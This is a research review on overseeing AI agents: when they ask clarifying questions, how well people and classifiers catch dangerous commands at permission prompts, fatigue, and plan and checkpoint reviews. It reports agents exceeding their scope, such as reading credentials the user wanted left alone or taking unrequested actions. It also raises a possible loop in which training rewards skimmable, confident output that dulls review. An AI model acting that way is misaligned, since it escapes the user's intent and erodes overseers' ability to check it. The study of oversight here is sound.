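*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how much an answer helps an agent, regardless of whether the agent can ask for it. Researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers took 84 of Pu and colleagues' altered tasks, switched off the question tool and supplied the missing fact themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent it at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the agent usually needed with full information. They tested four models with repeated attempts, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

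The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" facts are about what the user wants produced, "input" facts are about where the data is, and "constraint" facts are about the rules and limits.

| Missing fact | Full information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
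| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, coding | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, coding | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, coding | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool-use tasks, giving the model a fact about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but no longer helped by 70%. One task asked for data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further guidance the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An early message specifying CSV fixed this. When the message came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several actions, and when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

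The researchers conclude that facts about inputs stay useful until about halfway through, because an agent can make up for some missing information by looking around. Their results support this only weakly, since most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through, when success was 0.36, compared with 0.33 when the agent never got the fact.

The abstract also claims more generally that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the coding tasks contradict this. A constraint supplied at 90% still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and late facts about goals and inputs helped too, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. The design also flattens these curves, because some coding tasks took only one action with full information and all five messages therefore arrived at the same moment. The groups are small (12 to 31 cases per kind of fact in coding),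 and for goals, inputs and background context, agents did better with a message at 10% than with full information from the start, which is probably noise.

A late question therefore still seems worth asking when the agent can redo the work. The coding results don't show that asking late helps once the agent has done something it can't undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

The researchers gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran 100 sessions with each on office tasks with missing information, to see when the models would ask on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, although the researchers had warned in the prompt that critical information might be missing. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, long after the best time to ask about the goal.

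However, that comparison mixes two kinds of task. The steep curve for goals comes from the tool-use tasks. In the office tasks, agents rarely succeeded even with full information, and when they learned a fact about the goal made no visible difference. The researchers also label GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every session was missing some information, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much.

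The timing results seem to favour asking everything at the start, but HiL-Bench suggests that an agent can't. An agent can act on both results by settling what the user wants before it begins and asking about other gaps as it finds them, before it takes any step that depends on the answer.

### Failures that look like success

Huang and colleagues found a failure that is much easier for users to miss than an agent stopping or producing the wrong kind of file. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, and six more versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints of the complete version.

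| Version | Completed | Complied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal or context was unclear, agents mostly failed to finish, which the user would notice. When the constraints were unclear, the 73-point fall in compliance mentioned earlier was visible only in the record of the agents' actions. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full request, but they broke a rule in every task they completed. In one task, for example, an agent could set a directory's permissions correctly but also open a source of credentials that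 the user wanted left alone.

The zero in the last row is partly a result of the test's design. An agent can obey an unstated rule only by luck or unusual caution, and the researchers gave agents tools for the forbidden routes. So the figure is a better measure of what happens when a user leaves out a rule than of how careful the agent was. The figures for unclear goals also understate how well the agents did, because nobody answered their questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing.

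Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents seldom asked about constraints they had no sign of, so users do better to state such constraints at the start than to rely on the agent to ask.

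The estimate also suggests that agents notice a missing goal more readily than an ambiguous one. Success with ambiguous goals rose only from 25.0% to 31.6%, still below the figure for missing goals. Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail completely gave them a chance to notice that it was gone. If there are two planning meetings in March, "the planning meeting" is vague in the same way, because it reads like a complete instruction.

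### Asking about what matters

In HiL-Bench, every planted gap affects the result, so the test can't show whether an agent would waste questions on gaps that don't. Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide to test this. In each of its 43 planning tasks, an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts change the best plan, and many of those are paired with one that sounds equally important but doesn't. In the shared-ride problem, for example, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best routes, but the other's 10:40 deadline does not.

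When the four models had all the facts, their first plans were unworkable on 5–28% of tasks. When they had to ask, their first plans were unworkable on 58–98%. Three of the models asked regularly, and they slightly favored the facts that mattered, learning 39–52% of them and 32–41% of the twins before their first plan. This preference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked fewer than one question per task.

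Telling a fact from its twin is hard because the agent must consider how the plan would change under different answers. This is the value-of-information calculation, and the agents had an optimisation program that could have helped with it. However, the test makes asking harder than it is in real life, because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. It won't answer "any other constraints?", while a human dispatcher would probably respond with several useful facts.

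Pu and colleagues measured the gain in success per question. On the tool-use tasks, asking raised the success of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 percentage points, but Claude needed fewer than half as many questions. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rose from 69% to 91%. Claude asked in 11% and gained nothing, finishing at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gain per question can therefore make a model that asks too little look better than it is. Users care about the total gain minus the total bother, and GPT-5.2's extra coding questions may well have been worth it.

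### Unclear requests and hard tasks

An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure which to buy because the shop has hundreds of nearly identical ones, or because the user never mentioned a colour. Only the second problem calls for a question, but a single confidence score can't distinguish them. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models give two scores at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user for clarification.

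He tried this with five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Half of the requests were complete, so unlike HiL-Bench, the test included tasks on which the agent should ask nothing. He scored the models on whether they asked when a request was incomplete, again using the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With two numbers, the models averaged 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 with a single confidence score.

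The improvement is large, but an agent that asked on every task would score 0.67 on this measure when half the requests are incomplete. A fairer measure is how often the agent correctly decided whether to ask. The two-number method did so on about 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, so it did no better than chance on shopping. GPT-5.1 asked questions on only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of its shopping questions were about requests that were already complete.

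Average success across all of Matsnev's tests also fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. He suggests that judging the request took effort away from the task, but with about 100 tasks in each setting, a difference that small could be chance. He also found that under every method the models' stated confidence in their actions was higher than their actual success. The same overconfidence makes p hard to estimate in the basic rule for asking. Separating the two kinds of doubt seems right, but a fixed threshold on such unreliable numbers is a poor way to decide when to interrupt someone.

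### The harness and the instructions

The same model can ask much more or much less depending on the software around it (the harness). *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeated HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity all have a built-in tool for asking the user, but they rarely used it. In some cases the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation, when most HiL-Bench gaps appear.

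The researchers then added their own question tool and rewrote the instructions. When told that it must ask or fail the task, Codex went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, and from asking half a question per task to almost five. The same instructions raised Claude Code to only 12%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code, and tuning raised its success rate from 3% to 15%. Codex ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7, so the difference between them could come from the model or the harness.

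Huang and colleagues ran every model in every harness, so their design can compare the effects of the two. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, although NullClaw accounts for most of the harness effect. No harness was best for every model. Moving from a harness called OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. Of the five models, the two GPT models did best on complete requests but worst when something was unclear.

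A sentence about the user can also change how often a model asks. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in the session waiting to answer or that she was a busy executive, not to be disturbed over minor details. Over 300 runs, the model asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Its questions raised average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The model also asked less when the gap was harmless. It averaged about one question per run on critical gaps with the waiting user, and about one question per five runs on benign gaps with the executive. So the model could distinguish to some extent which gaps mattered and, when told the user was busy, could ask fewer questions in return for a smaller gain in progress.

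### Planted gaps and patient users

When researchers plant the gaps, they know what an agent should have asked, which they could rarely establish from real conversations. But they also choose how many gaps there are. Every HiL-Bench task has several, so an instruction to ask more is almost bound to help. Codex's jump to 53% shows that instructions can get an agent to ask, but not how the same agent would treat a request that was already clear. It might ask needlessly, since some models in Matsnev's shopping tests asked about complete requests more often than about incomplete ones.

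The simulated users are also unusually well informed. HiL-Bench requires each gap to have one exact answer, which the simulated user already knows. A real manager who asks for a list of "quick pit stops" may not have decided what counts as quick, and might need to see some data first. People also leave things out when they reply, as Tang and colleagues found in sessions with human operators. Agents that ask questions are therefore likely to recover more slowly with real users than these tests suggest, except where the simulated user refuses a broad question that a person would have answered.

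Finally, these tests don't measure how much questions disturb the user. Pass rates don't penalise questions at all. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant ones, but it gives a question about a label in a report the same weight as one about deleting a database, and it doesn't account for whether the user was busy. An agent with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 64%, and so does one with 50% recall and 90% precision. The first asks about almost everything that matters, but half its questions are irrelevant. The second asks few irrelevant questions but misses half of what it should ask about. Most users would want the first agent for a non-refundable booking, and probably the second for a rough draft.

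## Experiments with people: do permission prompts catch dangerous actions?

A permission prompt can work even if the agent hasn't noticed anything is missing, but only if the person who answers it judges the action correctly. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often people refuse requests they should refuse, and the results range from about one in seven to about two in three.

### A dangerous command in a routine session

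Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Even if the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. These counts imply that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 6 more commands than the classifier alone.

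Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed level. That is almost as low as the rate in ordinary use, where people refuse about 3% of all Claude Code's permission prompts. The fall looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who clicked fastest may have seen the most prompts, and part of the fall would come from differences between testers.

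The testers were also working in a disposable environment, where they may reasonably have thought that deleting files did no harm, so the result probably understates how carefully people guard their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which if anything should have made them more careful, and one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones is closer to real work than a test full of traps. The company was also testing a product it was about to make the default, on the kind of command the product is built to block. None of this easily explains a gap of 800 to 6, though the exact catch rates could be quite different elsewhere.

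The 89% means little without the rate of false blocks, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The experiment's published results include no such rate for the classifier or the testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about an earlier version of the classifier, gives figures from other data. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, that version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Its fast first stage, used alone, would have missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about twenty times the full classifier's rate.

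In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A clearly dangerous command that nobody requested is easier for the classifier to judge. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review much more carefully than the testers did.

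### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. In more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting the whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that reached outside the task, such as reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often, in 64.7% of cases, ran a script with the harmless name "analyze", although a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

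Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete old build files, a routine step before a new build. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused those seven actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time. About 79% refused to let the assistant announce their travels publicly, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Many may have been glad of the call, and their approval brought it within the assistant's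 scope, so some of these approvals weren't mistakes in the way that approving a destructive command is.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45.0% of the violations. Often the prompt didn't contain what they needed to know. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows.

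| Experiment | Share of requests to refuse | Share of those refused | Share of acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |

The most likely explanation for the gap is that people find more threats when they expect them. In the three experiments with higher rates, at least a third of the requests should have been refused, and the participants' only task was to judge requests. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and were shown one dangerous command without warning. No experiment has varied the share of dangerous requests while holding everything else constant, so this explanation is an inference.

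Another study of unsuspecting users is consistent with this. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. However, these people weren't prompted to judge a particular action, so they had to become suspicious on their own.

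### Habituation and automation bias

People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call *habituation*. Security researchers were measuring its effects long before AI agents existed, and Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) collects several of the older results. In a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt reported that users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A 2020 review of eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies found that attention to a warning starts to fall after two or three exposures. A review of 17 papers found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

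Overriding a warning can be the right choice, since many warnings are false alarms. But people who learn that a warning is usually false have good reason to stop reading it, and most permission prompts concern harmless actions.

Habituation could explain why Anthropic's testers got worse over a session. It's a less obvious explanation for why they approved 83% of dangerous commands early on, unless a handful of prompts was enough to dull their attention. Some of those early approvals may be due to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. It also cites research that found people monitor automation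 less closely when they are busy with something else, as Anthropic's testers were.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. Li and colleagues found that technical experts were more easily deceived in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

### Can supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem builds up over months and years as well as within a session. They start from Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. An agent's user also has to do her own work while supervising the agent, which produces material faster than she can read it. As she hands over more of the work, she loses the knowledge she needs to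 judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If a tired user approves whatever sounds fluent, training on her approvals rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage her to read less. They present this loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

The evidence that people lose skill is suggestive: reviews of critical thinking among students who rely on AI, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from developers that supervising agents is mind-numbing. Little of it tracks people who approve agents' actions over a long period. Supervision can also help in the short term. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people overseeing a web agent avoided manipulative page designs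 better than people working alone, although their attention narrowed and the work took more mental effort.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which requires following a whole plan as it unfolds. This difference might make adapting harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

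Their remedies fall into six groups, which they assembled mostly from research in other settings and did not test on agents:

- **Friction** makes the user think before answering, for example by recording her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. Experiments with AI advice found that such steps can reduce overreliance, but people may dislike systems that use them.
- **Decision design** saves her attention for choices that need it, by setting limits in advance or showing related actions together. Yan's experiment, described below, gives a mixed picture of limits set in advance.
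- **Monitoring** checks whether she is still paying attention, for example by planting known errors. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind, and it did expose poor reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.
- **Training** includes regular practice at doing the task without AI. Knowing about the risks may not be enough: in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Experience may work better, since over 90% of the people who perceived the risks in Li and colleagues' experiment said afterwards that they would be more cautious, though nobody checked whether they were.
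- **Scheduling** covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. The fall from 17% to 5% makes breaks sound promising, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention.
- **Role design** gives the job of reviewing to someone with the right expertise and nothing to gain from approving. A company can arrange this. The employee booking her own trip to London can't, because she is the one who wants it booked.

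### Asking less often

Anthropic's results suggest that dropping most prompts and keeping those about actions that matter wouldn't be enough to fix low catch rates. If seeing fewer prompts only kept testers as alert as they were early in a session, the testers would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. People might respond much better to prompts that appear once a week, but the experiment didn't test prompts that rare.

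Yan tested the idea more directly. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions in advance, allowed eight and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group refused those seven 53.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% in the group that was asked about every action. With almost half the prompts removed, people saved about 20 seconds but showed no sign of being more discerning. But the whole session took only about 11 minutes, so they had little fatigue to relieve.

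A third group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Yan couldn't establish why, but perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private data, though it would have blocked every unrequested reading of their messages and bank records without stopping anything the task needed.

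Two studies that model fatigue support asking selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that when reviewers tire, safety is greatest if the system asks about some actions but not all. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used simulated approvers and assumed rates of fatigue. It found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered, and that the best policy depended on the assumptions. Choosing those actions isn't easy, since reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky (a score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

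The harness can also ask less often by holding back the agent's changes until the user reviews them together. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that does this. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions to the user. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked right to the agent, so the user would have to catch them. Like Claude Code's saved copies of files, this doesn't help with an email or a ticket purchase.

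### What a permission prompt should show

The other response is to make each prompt easier to judge. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions, each seen by 20 people. The first was a conventional prompt, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third also included the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth connected the same facts in a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. This version didn't indicate whether the transfer would break the restriction, and people could open the evidence behind the statement.

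| What people saw | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Details, restriction and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Stating the consequence added a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People decided faster with the statement than with the log. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

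Better prompts also led people to refuse more harmless requests and to take twice as long to answer. Suppose one request in 100 were harmful and the rates in the table still held. The formula for a fallible reviewer implies that switching from the conventional prompt to the consequence statement would then be worthwhile only if the damage from a harmful action were about 19 times the benefit of a harmless one, even before counting the extra time. That is easily true of leaking a company's accounts, but not of most file edits. The rates also might not hold, because people who rarely see a violation may stop reading the consequence statement too.

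Even when users see the exact command a coding agent wants to run, they may not be able to tell whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what it changes, reads and tries to contact. On tasks that hid destructive behaviour inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. An AI model read Caper's reports and decided what to approve, so the experiment shows that the observed effects contain the information needed for a good decision, but not that a busy person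 would use it.

Developers already get a version of this from a diff, a line-by-line list of what has changed. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, though they may simply have been more careful people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action.

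For the trip to London, a prompt built on these ideas would give the price, the dates and the fact that the ticket is non-refundable. It would also quote the employee's request and show that the agent took the dates from the calendar entry for 8 March. She would then see the agent's assumption next to the purchase that depends on it.

The harness has to get the consequence statement right, though. In a separate test, the monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' prompt flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as lacking enough evidence to judge. A confident statement that left out the problem could reassure someone who would otherwise have looked more closely. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were quick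 to verify. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would notice an incorrect consequence statement.

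## Experiments with people: plan approval and checks during the task

Checkpoints and plan reviews show users more of the task than permission prompts do, so users might catch mistakes that a prompt wouldn't show. Experiments only partly support this. Checkpoints saved people time, mostly when the agent had gone wrong early. Plan reviews worked less well, because people often trusted bad plans and sometimes made good ones worse.

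### Checkpoints compared with one review at the end

Zhou and colleagues tested their scheduling model with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in three domains: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing Overcooked. In each domain, they did one task with checkpoints at the steps the model selected and a similar task with a single review at the end. The researchers planted an error at the same point in both tasks. Once the participant marked the first wrong step, the agent redid the work from there.

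The researchers fixed the length of each task, the error rate and the time the agent took to redo a step.

| Domain | Steps | Accuracy per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 15.6% |

Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. They saved about 29% when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, checkpoints made the task 4.5% longer, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent would have had little to redo without them. On the London trip, a check just after the agent has settled the dates would therefore be more useful than one after it has arranged the transfers.

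Every task in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would have no errors, and checkpoints would only slow those down. But a real run can contain several errors, and the first is more likely to come early than late, which favours checkpoints. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The agent's work took 78% of the total time, confirming took 13%, and diagnosing errors took 9%. With checkpoints, people spent more time confirming, but diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Much of the time saved was therefore time spent waiting for the agent, which matters less to someone who has other work to do. Participants may not have sat through all of the agent's working time, because sessions lasted about 15 minutes and six tasks at the reported average would take nearly 25. Some of that time was presumably calculated.

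Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred checkpoints and seven preferred the single review. Most (77%) disagreed that checkpoints had disrupted their work. Diagnosis took little time but mattered a lot to participants, and one described being confused at the end about which step to check. Each confirmation was 38% quicker with checkpoints because there were fewer steps to review. These results are good evidence for checking partway through, but the study didn't test whether the model's choice of steps beats a simple rule, such as checking every four steps.

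Participants also wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were easy, and many of them thought shopping was trivial. But the agent was least accurate at shopping, and checkpoints saved the largest share of time there, though the size of the saving may be partly because shopping errors came only early or late in the task. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for agents, so users who set the number of checks by how hard a task looks may put them in the wrong places.

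### Editing the plan and stepping in

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest experiment on plans, with 248 people recruited online. Participants worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulation. Some could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could review each action the agent proposed during the task and accept it, comment on it or replace it. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither.

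| Share of tasks with the right result | Plan left as it was | User could edit the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran alone | 54% | 47% |
| User could step in | 53% | 56% |

These overall differences could be due to chance, but they hide larger effects on particular tasks.

Three of the six plans were already correct, and on average people who could edit them made all three worse. In one of these tasks, the user wanted an alarm every weekday morning, except that Thursday's should move to the evening. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time when it ran alone with its own plan, but only 75% after people edited the plan.

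Editing did help with a bad plan for exchanging currency. The plan put the user's two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. The agent never succeeded with the original plan. People who could only intervene during the task never succeeded either, because they couldn't add the missing action. People who could edit the plan got the right result 10–13% of the time.

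That plan also looked plausible enough to win people's trust. It was tidy and covered everything the user had asked for, and 80–89% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it to produce the right outcome, even though a tutorial had covered the rule about one action per step. He and colleagues found similar misplaced trust in the other two flawed plans, but their measure is too strict here because they counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan was imperfect. The imperfect plan for the credit card bill led to the right result 78% of the time without any help. Being able to edit plans didn't make people better at telling which ones to trust.

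Stepping in helped most on a task involving a trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the results were still wrong even though people had seen every action. He and colleagues conclude that stepping in helps more consistently than editing plans. Their averages support this mainly for people who had also edited the plan, whose success rose from 47% to 56% when they stepped in. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a similar result from a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that use a computer, in which the strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

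Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people felt less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in. This lower confidence may have been reasonable, since about half the results were wrong. General trust in the agent was about the same in all four groups.

Even with a top-rated plan, GPT-3.5 produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 runs. It is a very old model, and a current agent would make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. The findings about people's judgement may hold for longer, since newer models presumably write even more convincing plans. The experiment can't show whether people review plans more carefully when more is at stake, because the three tasks with flawed plans were also the ones that people in a pilot study had considered riskier.

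### Sharing the work

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also take over at any moment, do a few steps herself and hand control back. On 27 web tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person's help. People working without the agent succeeded 89% of the time. They took about ten steps per task, compared with about one when they worked with the agent.

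However, the participants were three of the paper's own authors, and the gap between 95% and 89% is less than two tasks. With a much weaker model, the pair succeeded 81% of the time, worse than the person alone, even though the person took nearly half the steps. The step counts also leave out the work of watching the agent. A five-second window protects only users who look at every action, and in Zhou and colleagues' interviews before the 48-person study, six of eight participants said that even when they could interrupt an agent, they were unsure when to check on it.

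Magentic-UI lets users edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. Its results are less encouraging with real users than with simulated ones. Mozannar and colleagues paired it with a language model that played the user and had a human-written plan for each task. Success on 162 benchmark questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, and the agent asked for help on only 10% of them. Part of the gain came from the simulated user supplying the final answer on the 18% of questions where the agent gave none.

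In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company use the same system to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 were wrong, including ten of the 12 aquarium calculations. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. The controls clearly didn't prevent most of the errors in the aquarium task. They may have prevented others, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

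*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) addressed a problem in He and colleagues' work, where people couldn't change the plan once the agent had begun. The user and the agent share a plan inside a document, and each step belongs to one or the other. After any step, the user can correct the output, change the rest of the plan and run it again. Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on unfinished items from their own projects and compared it with a chat window connected to the same agent.

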